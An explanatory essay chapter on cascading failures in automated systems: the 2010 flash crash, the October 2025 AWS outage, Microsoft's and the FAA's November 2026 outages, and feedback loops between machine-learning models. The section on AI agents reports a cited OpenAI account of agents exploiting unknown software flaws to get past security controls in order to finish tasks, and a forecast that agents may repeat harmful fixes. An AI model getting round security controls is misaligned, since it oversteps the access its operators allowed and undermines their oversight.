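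The loop in E-mini futures had set off a cascade in individual shares, which kept falling after the futures were halted and began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40, some at a penny and others at $100,000. These prices came from stub quotes, offers that market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell) post far from the real price because they have to post something and do not expect anyone to accept. Many of the sellers were ordinary investors with standing instructions to sell if a share fell below a chosen price.

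The exchanges later cancelled trades at these extreme prices. This protected people who had sold at a penny, but it gave buyers another reason to stay away in a crash. If a trader buys a collapsing share and sells a related fund to offset the risk, the exchange may later cancel only one of the two trades. CME Group (2010) therefore asked regulators to set cancellation rules in advance and to abolish stub quotes.

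### Five seconds without trading

CME's automatic halt, Stop Logic, is designed for stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level. One such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. Before carrying out orders, the exchange's software checks whether a chain of them would move the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points either way, or a little over half a per cent. If so, trading stops for five seconds, during which traders can still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange then reopens with an auction that sets one price for everybody, as it does at the start of each day.

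The five-second halt gave trading programs plenty of time to respond, though it was too short for a person to think through the situation. Before the halt, a firm that wanted to buy risked doing so an instant before the price fell again. During the halt, no one could sell ahead of it, and the auction gave all buyers the same price. In a 2014 draft of their study of the crash, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues argued that such pauses force traders to coordinate their offers to buy instead of racing one another, and recommended using pauses more often.

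A single case cannot establish that the halt caused the recovery. The price had fallen so far in a few minutes that bargain hunters might have arrived at 2:45:33 anyway. Still, the timing suggests that the halt caused the recovery, as does the fact that the fund's program kept selling rapidly afterwards without pushing the price back down. The halt evidently worked by bringing buyers back, since the program's sales were still tied to trading volume.

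### The dispute over cause

CME Group objected to the emphasis on the fund, whose sale it called legitimate and consistent with market practice. It pointed out that the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the 5.7 million traded that day. The fund accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales in the 3½ minutes before the price hit bottom, and it sold more than half its contracts while the price was rising. CME had an interest in defending a customer and its own market, but nobody seriously disputes these figures.

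The first figure matters less than it seems, because volume counts a contract every time it changes hands. A better comparison is with what traders were willing to hold. The published version of *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that high-frequency traders and market makers together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts over the four days to 6 May. The fund wanted to sell more than twelve times as much. During the fall, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, and the fund's program sold about 35,000 in the same minutes. If everyone else had traded the same way, long-term buying and selling would have roughly balanced without the fund.

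The 5 per cent figure is harder to dismiss, though delay may explain part of it. A program that sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume sells less than 9 per cent of the current volume whenever trading is speeding up. If volume doubles in a minute, the program's share drops to 4.5 per cent. The program would then account for a small part of sales in the worst minutes because the hot-potato trading had grown faster than its selling.

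Kirilenko and colleagues studied how different kinds of traders behaved, using exchange records that identified the accounts on both sides of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They sorted the more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. They classed accounts that traded a lot but held little at the end of each minute and each day as intermediaries, and labelled the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders. These 16 accounts were responsible for 34 per cent of volume on the three days before the crash and 29 per cent on the day itself.

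They then measured, second by second, how the high-frequency traders' holdings changed with prices, and whether that pattern was different during the crash. They found no significant change in it while the price was falling, but the slower market makers' pattern did change. Most of the excess contracts went to a third group that could hold more, probably because its members were selling shares at the same time, which is the arbitrage that spread the fall to share prices.

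The paper's conclusion about high-frequency traders changed between versions. In 2011 Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by the way they responded to the selling pressure. The 2014 draft said that they "did not cause" it but contributed. The abstract of the final version says only that their trading pattern did not change. These statements are compatible, because the same behaviour can have different effects in different conditions. High-frequency traders routinely take the last few contracts on offer at a price just before it moves. On the three days before the crash, they made about 34 per cent of all sales to buyers who already had orders waiting, but 55 per cent of such sales in the last 100 contracts before a price drop. The 2014 draft argued that this only speeds up small price changes in a calm market, but can worsen a fall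 when sellers already outnumber buyers.

A test of each firm's program on a quiet day would therefore have found nothing wrong. But the evidence that the behaviour did not change is limited. The fall lasted only 808 seconds, so a modest change could have gone undetected. The data also covered only completed trades, so they could not show traders withdrawing offers to buy, and those withdrawals were a large part of what went wrong.

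In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead others about supply or demand. He faced 22 criminal charges, according to the online encyclopedia Encyclopedia.pub. The CFTC alleged that for over two hours on the day of the crash, his program kept large sell orders just above the market price and moved them away as the price approached. These orders would have made it look as if far more people wanted to sell than really did. According to the complaint, he switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall.

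Fox Business' *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest* reported the CFTC's view that Sarao had contributed to the crash. CME Group (2015) replied that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash, but that it would look at new information. This was a generous summary of the regulators' joint report, which began its account of the crash with a sale of futures. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The plea established that he had misled other traders, but not how much his orders mattered on 6 May. He had placed similar orders on other days when no crash followed, so they can hardly have been enough to cause the crash on their own.

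Chilton's judgement that "there was no one culprit" still seems the best. The fund's sale is the most plausible trigger, because its size matches the imbalance. But a market with many willing buyers would have absorbed it. Buyers were scarce partly because of the European news, the traders' small holdings and the firms' own safety pauses. Sarao's false orders may have discouraged some buyers too.

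### Price bands that apply everywhere

In *The Telltale Trade*, Daly was surprised that the joint report made no further recommendations, then suggested that regulators had little left to do beyond a trial of circuit breakers and a proposed audit trail. Both measures became permanent. Circuit breakers are a form of architectural governance, and the audit trail is an attempt to provide visibility.

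The market had a circuit breaker in 2010, but it stopped trading only if the Dow fell at least 10 per cent, and the Dow fell a little over 9 per cent that day. The exchanges later lowered the first threshold to 7 per cent and switched to the broader S&P 500. A fall of 7 per cent from the previous day's close now stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The market fell past the first threshold four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

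A market-wide circuit breaker does not stop a single share from dropping to a penny. In June 2010 the SEC therefore approved a trial that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent in five minutes. From 2013 the exchanges replaced it with Limit Up-Limit Down, which sets a band around each share's average price over the last five minutes, normally 5 per cent either way for large companies and 10 per cent for most others. No trade may take place outside the band. If the best offer stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, all exchanges stop trading that share for five minutes, and its main exchange then reopens trading with an auction.

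The bands apply to every exchange, so an order can no longer bypass one exchange's pause by being routed to another. They also cover trades with stub quotes, which the SEC separately banned in late 2010. A band works like the price cap that the book sellers lacked, except that it moves with the price, so nobody has to set a separate cap for each share.

Because the bands follow a moving average, they can miss a slow fall. A share that falls steadily by 1 per cent a minute stays only about 2.5 per cent below its five-minute average, so it never reaches the edge of a 5 per cent band, yet it loses about 26 per cent in half an hour. The bands leave such falls to the market-wide breaker or to people.

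### Halts that caused trouble themselves

On Monday 24 August 2015, after a weekend of alarm about the Chinese economy, US share prices fell steeply when the market opened. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading halts that day in 471 shares and funds, an average of almost three each. Most of these were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade like company shares but represent a basket of other assets. Many ETF prices came "unhinged from their underlying value", according to a description quoted by Encyclopedia.pub.

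Arbitrage normally keeps an ETF's price close to the value of the shares it holds. When the fund trades below that value, a trading firm buys the fund and sells the shares. The firm must know what the shares are worth and be able to sell them. That morning, many shares had not opened yet or were halted, so firms could not reliably price or sell them. Firms offered less for the funds, which fell to the lower edge of their price bands, and trading in them stopped too. The halt rule applied to each security separately, but it interrupted the arbitrage that kept fund prices in line with share prices.

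The bands also slowed the recovery, because they limit rises as well as falls. Suppose a fund worth $100 has dropped to $60 and its band is 10 per cent, which was the setting for heavily traded securities just after the opening. If each auction reopens the fund at the upper edge of its band, it reopens at $66, $72.60, $79.86, $87.85 and $96.63, with a five-minute halt before each. That is 25 minutes of halts to correct an obviously wrong price. A halt helps if it gives buyers time to arrive, but a security that can reopen only near its last mistaken price may need several.

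The exchanges afterwards changed how they reopen a share after a halt. If the orders waiting at the auction would produce a price far from the last one, the halt now lasts longer and the permitted range widens, so the price can move further in one step. The episode is evidence that the general idea can be kept but that its parameters matter, as the choice of hop limit does for email. Before the episode, no one had been able to test how 471 simultaneous applications of the rule would interact.

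Oil futures failed in a different way on 20 April 2020, when the price of the contract for May delivery fell below zero. It ended the day at minus $37.63 a barrel, so sellers were paying buyers to take the oil. S&P Global reported that the exchange's circuit breakers paused trading in that contract more than 30 times. The CFTC called the speed and size of the price moves exceptional despite these pauses.

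The important difference from the flash crash was that the contract was about to expire. Anyone who still held it would have to accept delivery of crude oil, and storage space was scarce early in the pandemic. The pauses gave buyers time to appear, but few people had anywhere to put the oil. The Joint Advisory Committee on Emerging Regulatory Issues, which the two regulators had set up, had foreseen part of this problem. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, it thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short if major news broke. The oil market's experience suggests that no length of pause is enough when there is a real shortage of buyers.

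### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Regulators took 147 days to publish their reconstruction of the 36-minute crash. Shares trade on many exchanges and private venues, each with its own records, and a customer's order might pass through several firms that used different reference numbers for it. Kirilenko and colleagues could follow every account in the E-mini only because that contract trades in one place. They reported in 2014 that the CFTC had cut off academic access to the data after their first results came out.

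As a remedy, the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail in May 2010, three weeks after the crash, and adopted the rule requiring it in July 2012. The trail is a single database of every order for US shares and share options. For each order, brokers and exchanges report when it was placed, changed, passed to another firm, cancelled or carried out, with times to the millisecond or finer, and a code that identifies the customer. Investigators can use the cancelled orders to detect spoofing, which they could not do with a record of completed trades alone. They can also follow one customer's activity across brokers without asking each broker for its records.

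The SEC approved the exchanges' plan for the database only in November 2016. The first contractor lost the job in early 2019, and a subsidiary of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, took over. Firms started reporting share orders in 2020, and the last major parts came into use in 2024, fourteen years after the crash that prompted the project.

It has also cost much more than planned. In 2016 the SEC expected the central database to cost roughly $50 million a year to run, and by 2024 the database's budget was about five times that. The larger expense falls on brokers, who must collect and report the data. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the whole industry would spend $1.7 billion a year, including the cost of the older reporting systems that the trail was meant to replace.

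The cost and contents of the consolidated audit trail have made it a political target. Critics object that the government should not keep a record of every investor's trades when it has no reason to suspect them, and that hackers would target such a database. In February 2025 the SEC told firms that they no longer had to report individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth. Firms still report customer codes, so an investigator can group one person's orders but has to ask a broker who the person is. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's 2023 funding decision, which had let the exchanges pass the whole cost on to brokers. The SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, also ordered a review of the system that year. By then the dispute was more about who should pay for the trail and how much it should record than about whether it would help regulators understand another crash.

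The SEC's database was meant to overcome fragmented records, and it would help investigators if 6 May 2010 happened again. However, the SEC's rule doesn't cover futures, which the CFTC regulates. The database would show the collapse of individual shares in fine detail, along with the arbitrageurs' share sales. It would not contain the fund's 75,000 futures contracts, the futures trading between high-frequency firms or the false orders of someone like Sarao. Investigators would still have to match the SEC's records with the futures exchange's, although they would have two sets to reconcile instead of dozens.

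The trail's data also arrives too late to stop a loop in progress. Firms must report each day's orders by 8 a.m. on the next trading day, which is over 17 hours after a sale that starts at 2:32 p.m. The SEC's 2010 proposal would have required much of the data in real time, but the final rule dropped this after firms objected to the cost. Faster reports would have made little difference to the flash crash. The price reached bottom 13½ minutes after the fund's program started, and in that time an official would have had to recognise the loop, decide that it was dangerous and persuade an exchange or a firm to act. CME's software acted in an instant, using the orders on its own exchange and no information about who was selling or why.

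## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Regulators needed months to reconstruct the flash crash, partly because every exchange and broker kept its own records. On the night of 19 October 2025, automatic programs disrupted one another inside a single company, which owned all the programs and logs. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out servers, databases and other services on which companies run their own software. The trouble began in its Northern Virginia data centres, where customers had difficulty reaching databases, starting new servers or keeping their applications connected for the next 14½ hours.

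In AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the company described three failures, each of which helped to set off the next.

| Time (Pacific) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The address record of a database service goes empty |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the record, but the program that manages physical servers stalls |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit that program's incoming work and begin restarting it |
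| 5:28 a.m. | The program recovers, and a second program starts on a backlog of network settings |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects a problem with health checks |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic failover |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed again |
| 2:09 p.m. | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |

### An old plan and an empty address record

The database service, DynamoDB, stores data for customers and for many of AWS's other services. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numerical internet addresses. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records because it spreads its traffic over a large and changing set of load balancers, which divide incoming requests among servers.

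Two programs keep these records current. The Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists the load balancers each name should point to and how much traffic each balancer should get, and the Enactor applies it. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor in separate groups of data centres, so the others can continue if one fails. Before a copy starts to apply a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

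Shortly before midnight, two of the copies collided:

1. Copy A checked its plan, found that it was newer than the last one, and began working through the names. Unusual delays forced it to retry several of them.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans. Copy B took one of these and quickly applied it to every name.
3. Copy A reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and replaced copy B's new plan with its own old one. Its check was out of date by then, and it did not check again.
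4. Copy B ran its usual clean-up, which deletes plans many generations older than the one it has just applied. Copy A's plan was that old, and deleting it removed every address from the record.

The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented any copy of the Enactor from applying a later plan. Engineers identified the DNS records as the source of the outage by 12:38 a.m. and restored them by 2:25 a.m.

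Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when separate processes act in a particular order. It was a one-time collision, not a feedback loop, because the old plan did not produce more old plans and no effect grew with each pass. Retrying a delayed update, deleting obsolete plans and running three copies of the Enactor were sensible precautions, but the collision could not have happened without all of them. With a single Enactor, for example, there would have been no second copy to delete the plan the first had just applied.

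The failure would not have happened if the Enactor had compared its plan's age with that of the current plan as part of updating each name. A rule against deleting any plan still in use would also have prevented it. AWS said it would fix the race and add protections against incorrect plans, but did not describe them.

### Leases that timed out before a program could renew them

Restoring the database started a different failure in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A management program keeps a lease on each physical machine by completing a status check with it every few minutes. The check depends on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired while the database was unreachable. Virtual servers already running were unharmed, but AWS could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

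When the database returned, the program tried to establish the missing leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and the program queued more work to retry them. AWS called the result "congestive collapse".

A simplified example shows why the program could not catch up. Suppose it can establish 1,000 leases a minute and handles requests in order, and each attempt expires five minutes after joining the queue. If 5,000 machines ask at once, they all get leases. If 20,000 ask at once, the first 5,000 get leases and the other 15,000 attempts expire. Those 15,000 machines then rejoin the back of the queue with new attempts. The program spends the next 15 minutes on the expired attempts, and by the time it reaches the new ones, they have expired too. Every five minutes it works through 5,000 attempts while 15,000 more arrive. After an hour the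 queue contains 140,000 attempts, and still only 5,000 machines have leases.

Even that is optimistic, because the 5,000 leases also need renewing. If the renewals wait in the same queue, those leases expire as well, and the program loses its progress. In this reinforcing loop, a longer queue causes more timeouts, which cause more attempts, which lengthen the queue.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation, and its engineers tried several measures before they limited incoming work and restarted selected machines at 4:14 a.m. The restarts emptied the queues. In the example, emptying the queue and then admitting 5,000 machines at a time would give the remaining 15,000 their leases in 15 minutes. AWS's program made no progress for almost two hours, then took 74 minutes to finish.

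### Metastable failure

Engineers call a failure metastable if it sustains itself after its trigger has gone. *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (Madory, 2026) applies the term, citing a 2021 paper by Bronson and co-authors, to a later outage at Microsoft, in which waiting users' devices formed a backlog large enough to keep the servers down by itself. AWS did not use the term, but the lease failure fits it. The database outage that triggered the failure was over by 2:25 a.m., but the expired attempts sustained it for another three hours.

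In the example, the program runs at the same speed and serves the same number of machines in its healthy and failed states. The only difference is the queue it starts with. This makes the weakness hard to find by testing, because a program that renews leases without trouble all year can still fail once its queue exceeds 5,000. Fixing the trigger is not enough to repair the system, and somebody also has to reduce the load or clear the backlog.

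Adding capacity can also work, but it gets harder with time. In the example, a program that established 4,000 leases a minute could have served all 20,000 machines before any attempt timed out. Five minutes later, it would need to handle 6,000 a minute to complete every new attempt in time, because it would also have to process the 15,000 expired ones. Changing the program to discard expired attempts unread would take far fewer resources.

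The empty DNS record also outlasted its trigger, but it was not a metastable failure because no feedback loop sustained it. The Enactors could not write to the record, so it stayed empty until engineers repaired it by hand, and then it stayed repaired. If they had repaired the leases one at a time without reducing the load, the queue would have caused the leases to lapse again.

### Health checks that removed working machines

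A new virtual server also needs network settings before it can communicate, and a program called Network Manager sends them. When new servers started to launch again at 5:28 a.m., Network Manager had a backlog of updates from overnight to send. By 6:21 a.m. it was falling behind, so AWS was starting servers that could not yet connect to the network.

The delay affected the Network Load Balancer, which distributes traffic among customers' servers. A separate health-check system regularly tests the machines involved and removes from DNS any that fail. It was bringing new servers into service before their settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the machines were healthy. When a later check passed, the system put the machine back. This repeated switching increased the health-check system's load and slowed it down. The late checks then triggered an automatic failover, which takes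 a load balancer's capacity in one group of data centres out of service and relies on the rest. Customers lost connections where the remaining capacity was too small.

This was very probably a second reinforcing loop, in which slow checks led to removals and the removals made more work for the checks. AWS described most of the links, but not whether the failovers added to the load on the checks. Engineers switched off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., an hour before the network settings were back to normal, so nobody found out whether the loop would have stopped when its trigger did. The evidence that this loop was metastable is therefore weaker than the evidence for the leases.

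A wider loop was also possible. Failed health checks caused AWS's automation to shut down some of the servers behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. Replacement servers would have needed network settings from Network Manager, which was already sending them late, and those delays were causing health checks to fail. AWS did not report such a loop, and its limits on new launches would have kept one weak.

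The three failures formed a cascade rather than a feedback loop, because the later ones did not affect the database. Each recovery sent the next program more work than it could handle at once. The fault in the database's records lasted 2 hours and 37 minutes, and the cleanup took nearly 12 hours.

### What AWS changed

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactor worldwide until it could fix the race condition. To address the feedback loops, it chose measures that don't depend on predicting the next trigger.

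One safeguard is a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. AWS did not publish the figure. Suppose, for example, that a load balancer has 30 machines in three equal groups, each 60 per cent busy. If faulty checks remove two groups, the remaining ten machines receive 180 per cent of the traffic they can handle and serve at most 56 per cent of requests. If the limit allows only one group to be removed, the remaining 20 machines run at 90 per cent and can serve every request.

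If two groups really have failed, the limit keeps ten dead machines in service, and half of all requests go to them and fail. But without the limit, the ten surviving machines would still serve at most 56 per cent of requests, and the overload might bring them down too. In this example, the limit does very little harm when the health checks are right and prevents an outage when they are wrong. It works whatever the cause, as a price cap or a market halt does.

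AWS also said it would slow the intake of work in its EC2 systems based on the length of the queue. In the lease example, a program that accepted no more than 5,000 attempts at a time would never enter the failed state. A third measure adds tests of the lease program's recovery to the existing tests of its performance at scale. The recovery tests are well chosen because the program had failed while it was recovering.

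### What a single owner could and couldn't do

AWS had most of the advantages that a supersystem lacks. It could inspect every log and order any team to change its program, and it published its explanation within about eight days. Its engineers still had not foreseen the collision or either of the loops, so visibility and authority helped them explain and stop the outage but not prevent it.

Even AWS did not fully know how its own services were connected. Customers of Redshift, its data analysis service, could not use one common type of login for queries in any region for about an hour and a half, because a defect had made Redshift depend on an identity service in Northern Virginia. AWS's customer support site switched to another region as designed, but a program that supplied account details then sent it invalid replies. The site's designers had planned for that program to return no usable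 response, but not for wrong answers that looked real, so the site locked out legitimate users. An accurate inventory of connections would have had to record what each program did with a bad reply as well as which programs it called.

AWS's customers could not inspect or shorten the lease queue. Those who kept copies of their databases in other regions could keep using them, although the copies fell out of sync with the data in Northern Virginia. Outsiders cannot check AWS's account of the outage against the logs, and the company had an interest in presenting the problem as understood. The account's detail and its unflattering admissions, such as the lack of a recovery procedure, are reasons to believe it.

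### AI agents as another layer of control

In all three failures, automation acted on partial information, and people fixed the problem by repairing a record, throttling a queue or switching something off. Some engineers now want AI agents to do that work. Boris Tane, who has founded a company based on this idea, argues that agents should respond to alerts first and call a person only when they cannot solve a problem.

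In an August blog post, *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) treated such agents as one more layer of control automation. He accepted that the job calls for something complex, since Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems, implies that a controller must be more complex the more situations it has to handle. But a more complex controller is also harder to understand when it fails. As evidence that agents can behave strangely, he cited OpenAI's account of security incidents in which its agents had exploited unknown software flaws to get past security controls. He wrote that a colleague who did that to finish a task would seem unreasonable.

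Tane expects an agent to recognise when it can't solve a problem and call for help. Hochstein worries that it will try a fix, make matters worse and try again. People who stepped in would then have to understand the original fault, the agents and everything the agents had changed, and might have to counteract agents that were still acting.

Hochstein was making a forecast. He cited no outage that had gone this way and did not discuss Amazon's, but the Amazon outage shows how his scenario could arise. An agent told to restore the lease program might reasonably have requested the missing leases again, and each request would have lengthened the queue. An agent that acts on a system and then reads the result forms a feedback loop, and the loop's gain depends on how the system responds at that moment. An agent that did what AWS's engineers did at 4:14 a.m. would have ended the failure sooner.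 Nobody can tell from an agent's record on routine faults which of the two it would do, because that night's problem had no precedent.

An agent's permissions affect how much harm it can do. Microsoft plans to use agents to help engineers analyse data about the health of its systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, which drew on Reuters reporting. If an agent can only read data and give advice, a person has to act on that advice. The person can still be misled, but cannot repeat a harmful fix hundreds of times a minute.

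### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

Microsoft announced those plans after its own outage. On 12 November 2026 Exchange Online, which many organisations use for email, failed around the world. The outage affected customers from 16:20 UTC that day until 16:10 UTC the next, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). In its final *Post Incident Report* (2026), Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in the gateway servers that connect users to the service. Three ordinary conditions exposed the defect: some servers were out of use for maintenance, traffic from the meeting and chat service Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its daily peak.

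The defective code had been in use worldwide for more than three months. It made processes compete for the same internal lock, and the problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reported that Microsoft had tended to run its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores. An automatic safety measure had moved the Teams traffic 15 hours earlier in response to a routing fault.

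A reinforcing loop then formed between the servers. When one stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to the others. With 14 per cent of servers out of use, the rest carried about 16 per cent more traffic than usual, and with 80 per cent out, each remaining server would have to carry five times its normal share. More than 80 per cent of the North American servers stopped responding. Once capacity there was exhausted, the system sent the traffic to other regions, which spread the failure. The barriers between the network's partitions failed to contain it. Madory's data from internet providers recorded the collapse from about 17:35 UTC. Half of the 32 locations that went dark had lost more than half their normal traffic within 14 minutes.

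Users' devices formed another loop because phones and mail programs kept retrying. Connection attempts rose to as much as 68 per cent above normal, while responses fell to about 73 per cent below it. When engineers brought servers back, they met the waiting traffic and failed again. The attempts at first looked like a surge in demand. Microsoft did not conclude until 19:20 UTC, three hours in, that the problem was the number of missing servers, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, patch it, restart it again and return it to use. They worked in large groups and restored traffic gradually.

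Like AWS, Microsoft had no recovery process for such a broad failure. One executive described a "fog of war", with diagnostic data scattered across tracking systems, and staff exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats. On 16 November Microsoft attributed the missing 14 per cent to an unrelated issue from the day before, but four days later it attributed them to planned maintenance. A single owner's first explanation may therefore need correcting, though Microsoft corrected this one quickly. It plans to make its failure zones smaller, divide up gateway capacity and change how Teams traffic moves during a failure, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

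### Grounded flights and disputed routers

The day after Microsoft's outage began, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. The cause was in a telephone and data network that the contractor L3Harris runs for the agency. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports testimony by FAA head Bryan Bedford that a technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, had tried to install a device on a fibre line without knowing it was faulty. An attempt in October had failed, but this time the technician forced the change through, and signals flooded the network over a backup copper line.

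The flood of about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds overwhelmed old equipment. It made the network unstable at 17 of the FAA's 22 main en-route control centres, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. L3Harris blocked traffic from two suspect sites, and technicians switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. Switching off that function would be a natural way to break a loop in which routers repeat one another's messages, but the public accounts don't give enough detail to establish that such a loop occurred.

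The parts belonged to different companies, which made the failure harder to explain. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), whose device the technician had installed, replied that the device had worked exactly as configured and that another manufacturer was responsible for the router that needed new software. Burke (2026) reported in *‘Incompatibility Between Two Different Network Routers’ Caused FAA Air Ground-Stop Network Shutdown* that Cisco, which made the older routers, would not comment. Another 68 similar devices had caused no trouble. Bedford called the problem a design flaw that nobody had noticed until three elements combined. Each company could be telling the truth about its own product, since an incompatibility arises between products. Almost three weeks later, the FAA was still evaluating a preliminary analysis, according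 to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

### What evidence would reveal a hidden link

More failures followed within days. On 16 November a software bug delayed some payments at JPMorgan Chase, and United Airlines held up departures. On 17 November Apple blamed an internal update for interruptions to its App Store and music service, and a classified internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down during maintenance. US officials and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected, according to Daily Sabah. That could mean that somebody looked in the right place and found nothing, or that nobody could look there, so it helps to consider what evidence each kind of link would leave.

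The timing suggests that Microsoft's disruption did not directly cause the FAA's ground stop. The disruption ended at 16:10 UTC on 13 November, more than four hours before the FAA stopped flights at about 20:30 UTC. Konkel (2026) reported in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop* that FAA officials saw no relation between the two. The detailed account of the technician's work also explains the ground stop without a link to Microsoft's disruption.

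The published causes suggest that the outages did not share a fault. Microsoft's defect was in a configuration that ordinary copies of Windows don't have, and the FAA's fault involved an unusually old network. A common fault was possible in principle, because the affected services share cloud providers, certificates and network vendors, according to Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam, quoted in TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years*. If a shared component had failed, it would appear in the victims' lists of suppliers, and its other users should have had trouble at the same time.

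The most plausible common factor is that organisations are rushing to install security updates because AI tools have made it much faster to find flaws. This could cause more outages everywhere, even among organisations that share no components. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the NSA's systems had failed to restart properly after updates prompted by an October alert about PHP, a widely used programming language. That alert cannot explain Microsoft's defect, which dated from July, or the FAA's long-planned move from copper to fibre. Microsoft said AI tools had not caused its outage, but it did not say what the July change was meant to fix.

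Testing this idea would require records of what each organisation changed and when. If haste were responsible, a larger share of outages should begin with an urgent security update than in earlier years, and organisations that updated fastest should have outages more often than similar ones that waited. That would show a common cause, but a feedback loop would also require the outages to lead to more rushed changes, for example if companies hurried out repairs that broke something else.

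The remaining explanation is coincidence, which is more plausible than the headlines suggested. Downdetector, a site that collects users' complaints about online services, received nearly 6 million US reports in the seven days to 16 November, the most in a year. But according to *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), it counted only three major outages over 30 days, compared with a typical five. If five major outages a month occur independently and at random, about one week in nine will have three or more.

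That calculation counts all outages equally, but two of these were exceptionally large. The researcher Rohit Krishnan judged the run to be probably the worst since August 2013, so it was rare in severity, if not in number. Its rarity does not identify a cause. The records that could do so belong to separate organisations, and so far only Microsoft has published a detailed review. In October 2025, AWS had the authority to collect and compare the logs of all the systems that had failed, but no one had that authority for this run of outages.

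## Machine-learning systems that affect each other through data

Amazon's programs disrupted one another through calls and queues, and its engineers could later trace these interactions in logs. Machine-learning systems can also form loops through shared data, when one model's output changes a database, a web page or people's behaviour and another model later learns from the result.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes several such links in a discussion of maintenance costs. Technical debt is programmers' term for the extra work a team creates for itself later by skipping work now.

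### Undeclared consumers and correction cascades

A model's predictions often end up in a file or log that anyone in the company can read. Engineers on another team, short of time, feed them into their own system because they are the most convenient signal available. Sculley and colleagues called such a system an undeclared consumer, because the model's owners don't know it exists. Any later change to the model, even an improvement, may then affect the other system.

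Suppose a model overestimates delivery times by ten minutes, and a second model that uses its logged estimates has learned to subtract ten minutes from them. When the first model's owners correct the error, the second model's estimates become ten minutes too short. The second model's owners changed nothing and may search their own code for the fault.

A correction cascade is a deliberate version of the same arrangement. A team that has a model for one problem and needs one for a slightly different problem trains a small second model to adjust the first one's output. Another team may then train a third model to adjust the second one's output. Sculley and colleagues warned that this can lead to an "improvement deadlock", where making any one model more accurate makes the whole system less accurate. They suggested training the original model to distinguish the different cases, or building a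 separate model.

Corrections run in one direction, so they form a loop only if something downstream affects the first model's data. In the delivery example, dispatchers might plan their routes using the corrected times. The routes change how long deliveries take, and the first model learns from the actual times when its owners next retrain it.

Software dependencies are easier to find than data dependencies, because a compiler reads the code and reports what each part needs. Few comparable tools existed for data in 2015. Sculley and colleagues recommended restricting access to a model's output, so that anyone who wants to use it has to ask. They also described keeping a frozen copy of another team's signal until someone has checked the new version. This involves the same trade-off between slack and stale measurements as the server pool, because the copy gradually goes out of date.

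### Direct and hidden feedback loops

In a direct feedback loop, a model influences which data it will learn from next. Suppose a program chooses which of two articles to show, and readers click on each 10 per cent of the time. After 20 trial displays of each, the first has three clicks and the second has none. A given article has about a one in eight chance of getting no clicks in 20 displays. If the program then always shows the article with the higher observed click rate, it never shows the second one again, so its estimate of zero for that article never changes.

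Sculley and colleagues suggested making some choices at random and keeping part of the data free of the model's influence. If the program has 10,000 readers a day and shows the second article to a random 5 per cent of them, it will record about 50 clicks on the first day and correct its estimate.

A hidden feedback loop connects two systems through the world outside them. The paper's main example is a web page where one system picks the products to show and another picks the related reviews. If engineers improve how products are picked, readers click more or less on the reviews, and the review system adapts to the new clicks. Its changes then affect how readers respond to the products. Each team can measure clicks on its own part of the page but can't easily tell how much of a change came from the other team's work.

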